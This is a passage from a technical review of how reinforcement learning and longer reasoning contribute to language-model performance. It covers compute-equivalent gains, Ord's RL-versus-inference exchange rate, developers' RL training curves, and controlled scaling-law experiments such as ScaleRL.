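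| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Most of the disagreement comes from how each method treats the mode without extended thinking. On MATH level 5, the reanalysis attributes 28 points to answers up to 30 times as long, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. Writing 2.5 times as many tokens, roughly what the model does without extended thinking, would then add 7 or 8 points. Ho and Berg's method counts those points as training, which would bring training's share to about 13 or 14 of the 34 points, or 40%, fairly close to an even split.

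The units also differ, because the reanalysis divides up percentage points while Ho and Berg divide up equivalent compute. In the worked example above, the rise from 50% to 77% is two thirds of the percentage points gained between 50% and 90%, but only 55% of the gain in compute on a logarithmic scale. The shares on Mock AIME are the least certain, because a straight-line fit eventually exceeds the maximum score of 100%. Training still has the smaller share if an S-shaped curve is fitted instead.

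Both analyses rely on the same guess about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's starting point. If it also had a better base model, reasoning training contributed even less at equal length. Both cover only one pair of models from one company, so they cannot show whether the split stays the same as RL budgets grow.

The contributions of RL and longer answers are hard to separate completely because RL teaches the model to make good use of long answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have gained much less from thirty times as many tokens, so it is reasonable to credit RL with most of the improvement. However, a developer pays for training once and for the extra tokens every time someone asks a question.

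### Why the gains do not multiply

Two techniques that are each worth 6 times the compute are not necessarily worth 36 times together, because each gain is measured against a model that has neither technique, and both may help with the same problems. Suppose two techniques in the worked example each raise the score from 50% to 77% on their own. If they solve the same extra questions, using both still gives 77%, worth about 6 times the compute. If each has the same chance of solving any remaining question, independently of the other, the score reaches 89%, worth about 26 times. Multiplying the two unrounded gains predicts 41 times, which would require a score of 92%.

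Techniques used together can contribute unevenly, as they did in AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. Its developers added six enhancements one at a time to a model with a billion weights, raising the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six slightly lowered the score when added, and two produced essentially all of the net increase. With all six, a model trained with about a sixth of the compute beat the original, so together they were worth about a 6-fold increase in training compute.

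Gains are also hard to combine when they were measured on different tasks. Toolformer's calculator helps with arithmetic, and a verifier trained on maths solutions does not help with translation, so multiplying their gains gives a figure that applies to no actual task. Some gains also grow with scale, so we cannot safely multiply a gain measured on a small model by one measured on a large model. Davidson and colleagues expected strongly diminishing returns from combining techniques, but found too few studies that reported both individual and combined results to estimate them.

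### From a single jump to a yearly rate

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't account for time, so the annual rate it implies depends on the period chosen. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and a preview of o1 in September, so a tenfold gain over those four months would be a 1,000-fold gain per year. If developers found a technique of that size every two years, the rate would be about 3.2-fold per year. If reasoning training were never repeated or improved, it would add nothing to the rate after its first use. Davidson and colleagues suspected that majority voting and picking the best of several answers were one-time gains. They expected more improvement from tools, fine-tuning data and agent programs, where later techniques had already replaced earlier ones.

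Evidence from later models suggests that reasoning brought a jump in capability and a faster trend. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later results. On three measures, two straight lines worked best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

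The faster trend does not isolate the effect of better methods, because developers were also spending more on RL and on each answer during the same period. The trend is in units of capability, and several other accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well.

*Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, written for SaferAI's work on risk assessment, tries to convert the gains in the 2023 survey into a rate over time. It reaches only very rough estimates and concludes that the data are insufficient. It has to assume an "average task", which it acknowledges is ill-defined, and it leaves open how well different enhancements combine.

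In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) informally estimates that post-training enhancements contributed a factor of 3 a year to the scale-up of AI training between 2018 and 2024. The footnote, quoted in the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, multiplies this by growth in training compute (4.2 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8, Epoch AI's pre-training rate) to get 35 times a year. The averaging period ends in the first half of 2024, before reasoning models, so the factor of 3 cannot measure progress in RL for reasoning.

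Anthropic uses the total to estimate that two years' worth of progress in one year would be a gain of about 1,000 times. With a rate of 1.5 instead of 3, the gain would be about 300 times. Over six years, a rate of 3 times per year compounds to 729 times, the same as three techniques that each give a gain of 9 times with no overlap. The 2023 survey contains enough gains of that size to make this possible on some benchmarks, but it gives little reason to expect so little overlap.

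*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes this factor of 3 in its estimate that effective training compute grows more than 30 times a year. It notes that nearly all the enhancements in the 2023 survey date from 2022 and 2023. It also suggests that the factor could raise the growth of total AI research effort from 25 to 75 times a year. This is doubtful for techniques that work by using more inference, because a developer who uses ten times as much compute for each answer can run only a tenth as many copies of the model.

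No one appears to have published a repeat of Ho and Berg's calculation with 2026 models. Doing so would require matching models with and without the technique, and benchmarks on which neither scores close to perfect.

Controlled experiments could avoid guessing about companies' models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* trained a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million weights and measured how much compute individual changes saved in reaching the same prediction error. This approach may be much harder for reasoning training. In his February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and that it became important only at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

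## What developers' own training curves show

Developers run reasoning training at the scale where it becomes worthwhile, and a few have published charts showing how much a model's scores on particular tests improved with more RL compute during training. The companies left out most of the absolute numbers, so much of the debate is about how to read the axes.

### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 in September 2024, plots the model's Pass@1 accuracy on AIME against training compute in one chart and against the compute used to answer in another. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The announcement also lists the scores of released models on AIME 2024: 9.3% for GPT-4o, 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1.

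The compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart, often called a log-linear trend, means that each further gain of, for example, 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that these charts look like healthy progress while the cost grows exponentially. The axes for training compute and compute per answer also cover very different amounts. A reader of *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but far less on each answer.

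The original charts had no numbers on the compute axes. OpenAI later released a version with relative numbers, in which each chart spans a factor of about 100 in compute. In its April 2025 launch video for o3, OpenAI plotted o1 and o3 on one chart. The o1 points cover three orders of magnitude of compute and the o3 points cover one more, and the score rises from about 26% to 88%.

The presenters did not say what kind of compute the axis measured. In a May 2025 post for Epoch AI, Josh You argues that it is almost certainly RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that compute covered all its training.

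### Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) uses these charts to compare the effects of adding compute at inference and in RL training. Using 100 times as much compute per answer raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, and its slope is nearly the same in the o3 chart, which covers a wider range.

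| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase | Logits per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100× | 20% → 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| o1, RL | 100× | 33% → 66% | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000× | 26% → 88% | 15.5 | 0.76 |

At 15.5 to 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 to 7,400 times as much compute. Ord rounds this to 10,000 times, or four tenfold increases. The same rise takes two tenfold increases in inference, so a tenfold increase in RL compute gives about the same gain as half a tenfold increase in inference, or roughly three times as many tokens per answer.

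Ord checks this rate against OpenAI's charts of score by tokens used. In those charts, o3 reaches a given score with about a third of the tokens that o1 needs, as expected at this rate from a tenfold increase in RL compute. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Ord says this is consistent with another tenfold increase, but he has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison cannot test the rate.

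Ord finds about the same inference slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for OpenAI's reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. For some other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

Ord also compares RL with pre-training. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last, which has about the same effect as using 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord takes this estimate from Jones (2021), which experimented with board games, and from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). To convert inference compute to RL compute, Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, so one such jump would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. This result is much less reliable than the AIME comparison because it relies on two rough conversions and on the trends continuing far beyond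 the measured range.

### What a tenfold increase costs

A shallow slope matters little while RL uses little compute compared with pre-training. If RL uses a fraction r of pre-training compute, increasing RL compute tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pre-training | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
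| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 9.2× |

In the first row, spending 9% more on training gives the same improvement as tripling the tokens in every answer, which would raise the cost of every use. The extra training is very good value for a widely used model. In the third row, the same improvement requires 5.5 times the training budget.

Ord believes that at least one company had reached the third row by mid-2025. In its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, xAI showed a chart of compute by model generation in which Grok 4's RL bar is about as large as its pre-training bar. In November 2025 Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimates that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold, while total training cost at most doubled. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's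 data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord therefore expects one or two more cheap jumps, from scaling RL by another 10 or 100 times.

### How much compute RL was using

The cost argument depends on RL's share of the total, which OpenAI has not published for o1 or o3. In May 2025, Josh You tried to estimate it from models with more public detail. He cites his colleague Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and took 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. That would have cost about $1 million, or 20% as much as pre-training R1's base model. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, which implies that Erdil's estimate was more than three times too high.

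Nvidia disclosed 140,000 chip-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion weights. Assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, Josh You estimates that this took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train the original Llama model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less. Its RL stage had 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10^19 operations, under 0.01% of the compute used for pre-training.

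Both models scored well, but their small RL budgets are weak evidence of how much RL o1 or o3 needed. Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned them on reasoning written by stronger models, R1 and o3-mini respectively. Much of the RL that produced their skills was therefore done in training those stronger models.

The largest training runs at the time used over 10^26 operations in total. Since R1 and Nemotron Ultra had already used more than 10^23 for RL, You reasoned that leading developers were probably less than three orders of magnitude from the limit. He therefore expected RL's rapid growth to last only about another year. At the slope of the o3 chart, three tenfold increases in a year would add about 46 points to a score in the middle of the scale, while the fourfold yearly growth he expected afterwards would add about 9 a year.

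Progress could be faster than compute growth implies, according to You, since data and algorithms may have produced most of the gains so far. But he says developers may run short of suitable problems, and the experiments needed to choose problems and graders may use far more compute than the final run.

### Problems with reading the slopes

The o3 chart combines the effect of extra RL compute with the effects of other changes. OpenAI (2025) announced that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", so some of the 62 points may come from longer answers. OpenAI also had several months between the two models to improve its methods and training problems, and it may have changed the base model. If any of these changes contributed to the gain, RL compute alone adds fewer than 15.5 points per tenfold increase, and Ord's exchange rate is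 too favorable to RL.

There is some evidence that more RL helped. OpenAI reports that o3 beats o1 on AIME 2025 at every level of cost per answer, so longer answers cannot explain the whole improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, Nat McAleese of OpenAI attributes o3's better performance to the larger scale of its RL. He was in a position to know, but OpenAI has published no experiment that changes only the compute.

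The dots may also be successive snapshots of one long run, as Ord's description of "training progress" suggests. A developer with a hundredth of the budget would tune its settings for a short run and would probably do better than the long run had done a hundredth of the way through. If so, the slope across separately tuned runs would be shallower than the published slope.

A percentage on AIME is also a poor measure of capability, so the first table gives the slopes in logits as well. In logits, the RL slopes are 50% and 55% of the inference slope, so the two-to-one ratio does not depend on using percentages. But AIME has short answers that a program can check, the kind of task RL trains on most directly. Ord knows of no RL curves from OpenAI on other benchmarks. Because other companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, he infers that their RL scales no better, but models can reach similar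 scores with very different amounts of compute.

### Replies to Ord

Ord posted an earlier version of the argument online in October 2025, and several readers challenged it. One objected that the exchange rate holds only while more RL and more inference both still help. Extra inference eventually stops helping, and RL raises the level at which it stops. If 10,000 times more RL were always worth 100 times more inference, xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by letting the pre-RL version think 100 times longer. The reader doubted that this would work.

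Ord agreed that RL lets a model make good use of longer reasoning, and said most of RL's benefit comes this way, so each use of the model costs more. The reader expected customers to accept the higher cost, because models that can do longer tasks are worth more, and thought the next thousandfold increase in RL would help at least as much as the last. Ord replied that many subscribers pay about $1 a day and few would go beyond about $10, which leaves room for one tenfold increase in tokens per question. After that, he said, usage could grow only as fast as the cost per token falls, which he puts at about threefold a year. He thought some business uses, such as coding, might have more room.

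A second reader questioned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had linked it to how little information one score per rollout provides compared with pre-training. But if RL needed 10,000 times more compute at every stage, the curve would move to the right and keep the same slope. The slope would fall only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

Longer rollouts could have this effect. Suppose the score S rises with the logarithm of the number of training steps n, and rollout length grows in proportion to n^k. Total compute C then grows as n^(k+1), so:

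$$S = a + b\log n = a' + \frac{b}{k+1}\log C$$

During R1-Zero's training, average response length grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. This corresponds to k = 1, where 100 times more compute gives only 10 times more steps, which halves the slope. Ord worked out this case in his reply to the reader. The reader then noted that developers could improve the slope by controlling rollout length. He also expected the slope to improve as companies spent more on new training problems, because RL compute had at first been much cheaper to expand than data. He guessed that matching 100 times more pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, compared with Ord's estimate of a million times more.

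Ord said that his main claim was about compute, which he expects to contribute less to AI progress than before, and that overall progress also depends on other things. He conceded that he had put one sentence too strongly in the October version, where he wrote that we "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. In the November paper, he wrote that we "may be losing" it.

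### Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) has one of the few newer RL curves from a large developer. Meta reports log-linear growth in both Pass@1 and Pass@16 on the training problems, and smooth improvement on a separate set not used in training.

Pass@1 and Pass@16 both rise, so RL seems to help the model solve problems that it previously failed even with sixteen attempts. If RL only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally, Pass@1 would rise towards Pass@16 while Pass@16 stayed flat. This supports the first reader's objection in the dispute about plateaus, but the evidence is limited because Meta reports Pass@16 only for problems the model trained on, and the model may have partly memorised their answers.

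Meta measures RL compute in steps. Each step takes more compute as answers lengthen, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps can be shallower when plotted against compute. Muse Spark's answers did not lengthen steadily, because Meta penalised long reasoning and the model's reasoning became shorter for a period on some tests. No one outside Meta can convert the model's curve into a slope comparable with Ord's.

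Meta also claims to match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) links this gain to a rebuilt "AI stack", but Meta says it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models trained with the new pre-training recipe, so the figure does not include RL. Three months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) described large improvements in coding and computer use but did not report how much RL compute went into them.

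### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, also from 2026, gives much more detail. The model has about a trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. Microsoft AI avoided training it on the outputs of other companies' models, so RL started from a model that had never seen a reasoning trace. Microsoft AI reports log-linear improvement over thousands of steps, with Pass@1 rising on AIME 2025, on a hard set of programming-contest problems, and, in a separate run for coding agents, on SWE-bench Verified. The finished model scores 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

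The developers describe several measures that kept training stable for so long:

- They adjusted the clipping limit, which DeepSeek had set by trial, after every step. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it fell below a target, they raised the limit so that the model could explore more, and when it rose above the target they tightened it.
- Standard clipping leaves some updates unlimited, and these occasionally caused enormous changes to the model. The developers added a hard outer limit for all of them.
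- The program that generates rollouts and the one that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Over long rollouts these errors can add up and make training collapse. The developers used the same 16-bit number format in both programs and replayed certain choices made during sampling, such as which parts of the network had processed each token.
- They discarded rollouts from a version of the model more than eight updates old.

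Two other choices saved compute. The developers first limited answers to 8,000 tokens, because a weak model rarely benefits from long reasoning, and then doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. They also tested each problem with 16 rollouts and dropped it unless between 5% and 80% (1 to 12) were correct. For the remaining problems, they generated another 128 rollouts and trained on those problems where between 10% and 80% of the new rollouts were correct. Dropping a problem after the first test saves 128 of the 144 rollouts.

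The developers also needed a lot of data. Their mathematics and science set has over 5 million samples. For coding, they turned 4.87 million proposed changes to public software projects into 265,617 working training environments. More and better problems may therefore explain part of the steady climb, alongside compute and stability.

The published curve also joins several runs with different base models, length limits and infrastructure. When early runs collapsed, the developers fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on rollouts they had already collected (self-distillation) and resumed RL from there. They used the same method to switch to newer base models as training continued. The curve shows that a developer can keep improving a model for thousands of steps, but it does not show how much a fixed recipe gains from each tenfold increase in compute.

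### Whether the 2026 reports give an efficiency gain for RL

Microsoft AI calculates pre-training efficiency gains much like the compute-equivalent gains above, but uses prediction error instead of a benchmark score. It trains a baseline design at several sizes to get a curve of error against compute. The gain depends on how compute is measured. One alternative network design had a gain of 1.03 measured by arithmetic operations but only 0.82 by training time, so the company did not use it.

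Neither the Muse Spark curves nor the MAI-Thinking-1 curves allow this calculation for RL. It would require the compute used by several RL runs of different sizes with an old recipe and at least one run with a new recipe, all starting from the same base model. Meta shows one recipe and measures training in steps instead of compute. Microsoft AI says its largest RL job used 4,864 chips, 4,096 of them to generate rollouts, but total compute also depends on how long the job ran. Its self-distillation experiments compare versions of the recipe but don't convert the differences into compute.

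As with compute-equivalent gains, the result would depend heavily on the slope. On the o3 chart, where a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15.5 points, a better recipe that adds 5 points at the same compute matches the gain from using 2.1 times as much RL compute. If the true slope were half as steep, the same 5 points would match the gain from using 4.4 times as much. So if Ord is right that more RL compute improves performance only slightly, even small improvements to the recipe match the gains from large increases in compute. Researchers can estimate such slopes by training many models under the same conditions, as in experiments that fit scaling formulas to RL.

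## Controlled experiments on scaling reinforcement learning

Developers' published curves reflect other changes besides RL compute. Isolating the effect of RL compute takes many training runs from the same starting point, with one thing changed at a time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as they cite for R1-Zero, but their chips were newer.

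### The design choices

Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on reasoning traces, then trained it with RL on mathematics problems from a public set of about 53,000, holding out 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each held-out problem. The pass rate is the average share of correct answers.

Their baseline was close to GRPO, with 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They changed one choice at a time in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours and estimated the ceiling, which is the pass rate that each version would approach with unlimited compute. These changes mattered most:

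- **Arithmetic precision.** Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduces the mismatch between generation and updating that the MAI-Thinking-1 team also had to correct. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
- **The update rule.** A newer rule called CISPO replaces GRPO's clipping. It caps a token's weight in the update instead of ignoring the token, which raised the ceiling by a large margin.
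- **Continuous generation.** In a set-up called PipelineRL, the generating machines receive new weights in the middle of a rollout and carry on writing. Training was much faster because machines spent less time idle, and the ceiling was about the same or slightly higher.
- **Filtering.** Leaving out groups whose rollouts all had the same score raised the ceiling. So did dropping any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

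Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then returned one component at a time to its old setting, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The versions differed mainly in how quickly they improved. Their ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other, which is the margin of error the team estimated from three repeated runs.

The two tests therefore disagree about what raises the ceiling, probably because the baseline was unstable. After about 3,500 GPU-hours, more than 10% of its rollouts were hitting the length limit and training broke down. The precision fix kept training going until about 6,000 hours, and CISPO until about 7,000. A ceiling estimated from a run that is about to collapse partly reflects the instability. Once several components prevent the collapse, removing any one of them does little harm. The precision fix still helped on a larger model,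 Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion weights for each token.

In slides for ICLR 2026, Khatri and colleagues still list the update rule and the precision fix as choices that raise the ceiling, and PipelineRL and problem filtering as choices that improve speed. They add that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling. The paper is less consistent about PipelineRL. Its abstract describes PipelineRL as affecting speed, while an appendix lists it among the few choices that change the ceiling.

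The ScaleRL paper also compares ScaleRL with reimplementations of four published recipes. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, 0.61, while the version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. These comparisons used a single small model, and the team that designed ScaleRL also set up the other recipes. ScaleRL contains no new method, so the improvement came from combining and stabilising techniques that other groups had already published.

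### The log-sigmoid law

To estimate ceilings from short runs, Khatri and colleagues fitted this formula to the pass rates:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula is called the log-sigmoid law because it gives an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It assumes a fixed model and fixed training problems.

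The researchers fitted the law to the first half of each 16,000-hour run and predicted the second half. They did the same for the 100,000-hour run. For Scout, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict performance up to 45,000 hours. The predictions closely matched the later results.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. Researchers usually fit power laws to pre-training. A power law fitted to hours 1,500 to 50,000 of the 100,000-hour run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at hour 5,000 lowered the prediction to 0.74. The log-sigmoid law predicted 0.645 from both ranges, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65.

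The test was easier than the compute involved suggests, because the curve was already nearly flat by 50,000 hours. If the pass rate started at about 0.2, the fitted curve rises by only about 2 percentage points over the next 50,000 hours, about the same as the margin of error. It would be much harder to predict a ceiling from a run that has not yet made half of its gain.

### Why the measured gain depends on the target

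The law makes it possible to calculate the efficiency gain from a better recipe, which the developers' curves did not allow. Solving the formula for compute gives:

$$C = C_{\mathrm{mid}} \left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

Suppose R₀ is 0.2, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000, and a better recipe raises only the ceiling, from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Target pass rate | Compute with a ceiling of 0.8 | Compute with a ceiling of 0.9 | Gain |
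|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 | 167 | 1.2× |
| 0.60 | 2,000 | 1,330 | 1.5× |
| 0.75 | 11,000 | 3,670 | 3× |
| 0.85 | Out of reach | 13,000 | Undefined |

The same improvement is equivalent to 1.2 times or 3 times the compute, depending on the target, and at a target of 0.85 the gain has no finite value. If a recipe instead halved C_mid, the gain would be twofold at every target below the ceiling. A yearly rate of progress for RL therefore means little without a stated target, and a target close to the old recipe's ceiling makes progress look very fast. Scale-dependent gains in pre-training cause a similar problem.

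In ScaleRL, raising the limit on rollout length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the fitted ceiling on pass rate from 0.610 to 0.645 but increased C_mid from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, so which limit is better depends on the target. With a starting pass rate of 0.2, the fitted curves imply that the longer limit needs about 3.5 times as much compute to reach 0.55, is about 10 percentage points behind at 16,000 GPU-hours, and moves ahead only after roughly 40,000. They also imply that only the longer limit can reach 0.63. A laboratory limited to 16,000 GPU-hours per run would probably reject the longer limit, despite its higher ceiling, unless it trusted the fitted ceiling more than the scores it observed.

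Larger batches gave a similar trade-off, with slower early progress and a ceiling of 0.645. The highest ceiling, 0.71, came from the larger Scout model, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. Some apparent gains in RL efficiency can therefore come from a better starting model.

### How to divide a fixed number of rollouts

Khatri and colleagues mostly kept the shape of each training step fixed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how developers should divide a fixed budget of rollouts. They write the total as:

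$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here B_p is the number of problems per step, n is the number of rollouts per problem, and M is the number of steps. With 32 problems per step, a budget of about a million rollouts allows 4,096 steps with 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 steps with 512.

The best number of rollouts per problem, n, rises with the compute budget up to a limit. With a small n, the model improves quickly at first but levels off early, while with a large n it keeps improving for longer. On easy problems, which the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, the best n rose to 512, and values up to 2,048 did no better. On hard problems, which it solved in at most one attempt in sixteen, the best n stopped rising at a lower value, and an n of 512 gave worse final results because too much of the compute went to problems that the model never solved.

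The number of problems per step mattered less than n. On the easy set, varying it changed the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for varying n. On the hard set the two effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng, Xie and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest number of problems that keeps training stable, then using the rest of the budget first to increase n and then to run more steps.

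For a single problem, theory favours many small updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, where learning one problem makes the model worse at another. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. Larger groups made progress more even across problems.

This result seems to conflict with ScaleRL, where changing n between 8 and 32 left the fitted ceiling between 0.585 and 0.610. But Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems, and they tested a much narrower range of n.

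The best settings also depended on the problem set. Two penalties, one that keeps the model's choices varied and one that discourages drift from the starting model, helped on the easy set and destabilised training on the hard set. With 6,000 problems, performance improved up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500, it stopped improving at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. Extra compute therefore stops helping sooner when a developer has few problems. A recipe tuned on a small budget or on one problem set can also do badly in another setting for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

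### How far the fitted curves reach

The rising part of an S-curve looks almost straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and many RL runs end before the curve flattens. Researchers therefore also fit a simpler log-linear law, R(C) = R₀ + b ln(C/C_ref), where b is the gain for each unit increase in ln C and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score R₀. Because this law has no ceiling, it predicts scores above 100% at high enough compute.

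In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on benchmarks that differ from the training problems. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

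The two curves were almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The mixed run levelled off, and the log-sigmoid law predicted its average score better. Extrapolation to about twice the compute was reliable for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short-range predictions. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the fitted ceiling is 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7% at step 200, which leaves about 12 points of room for improvement under the first fit and about one under the second. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on the same test is 100%, the highest value the procedure allows. A compute-equivalent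 gain calculated near any of these ceilings would be almost meaningless.

The training data also changed the slope. On AIME 2024, the mathematics-only run gained about 13 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the mixed run gained about 22. Both runs used the same algorithm and base model, so the difference comes from the mixed run's additional problems, which were of another type and increased the total by about a tenth. OpenAI's o3 chart has a slope of 15.5 points, which is between the two.

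Cheng, Huang and colleagues also derive both laws from a simplified model of RL, in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. The derivation holds only over a limited range of compute, and they say that longer forecasts need separate tests.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested longer forecasts for RL outside language models by training agents to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Using small amounts of compute, they fitted rules for predicting the best training settings, then checked the rules with ten times as much compute. In Craftax, the predicted settings scored 63.5, compared with 64.8 for the best settings found by search. They also used the rules to plan a run with 100 times as much compute, which set a new record on Craftax.

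The performance forecasts worked only with an Elo rating, which ranks each agent by how often it beats the others' scores. This rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, while the average game score did not extrapolate well. In Craftax, the best model size still did not grow steadily at the smallest compute budgets. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL tasks. Language-model RL might be predictable over more than a twofold range, but experiments so far have not shown this.

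### Whether RL adds ability

The base model may set the fitted ceilings, if RL only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. Researchers test this with Pass@N, which Meta used for Muse Spark, but they allow many more attempts. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, RL could raise Pass@1 from 0.5% to 50%, but Pass@1024 would hardly change because it starts at 99.4%.

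Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe two 2025 studies that reached opposite results on whether RL increases the number of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that RL improved results with few attempts per problem, but that with many attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than its base model. Liu and colleagues, in a project called ProRL, found that prolonged RL increased the number of problems a model could solve. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a small model of 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

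Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. They drew 1,024 answers per question from Qwen before RL, after RL on mathematics, and after RL on mathematics and code. BoxNet is a planning test in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets.

| Benchmark | Pass@1: base | Maths RL | Maths and code RL | Pass@1024: base | Maths RL | Maths and code RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
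| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Pass@1 rose in every row, while Pass@1024 rose in some and fell in others. By contrast, after RL on mathematics, Google's Gemma model's Pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%.

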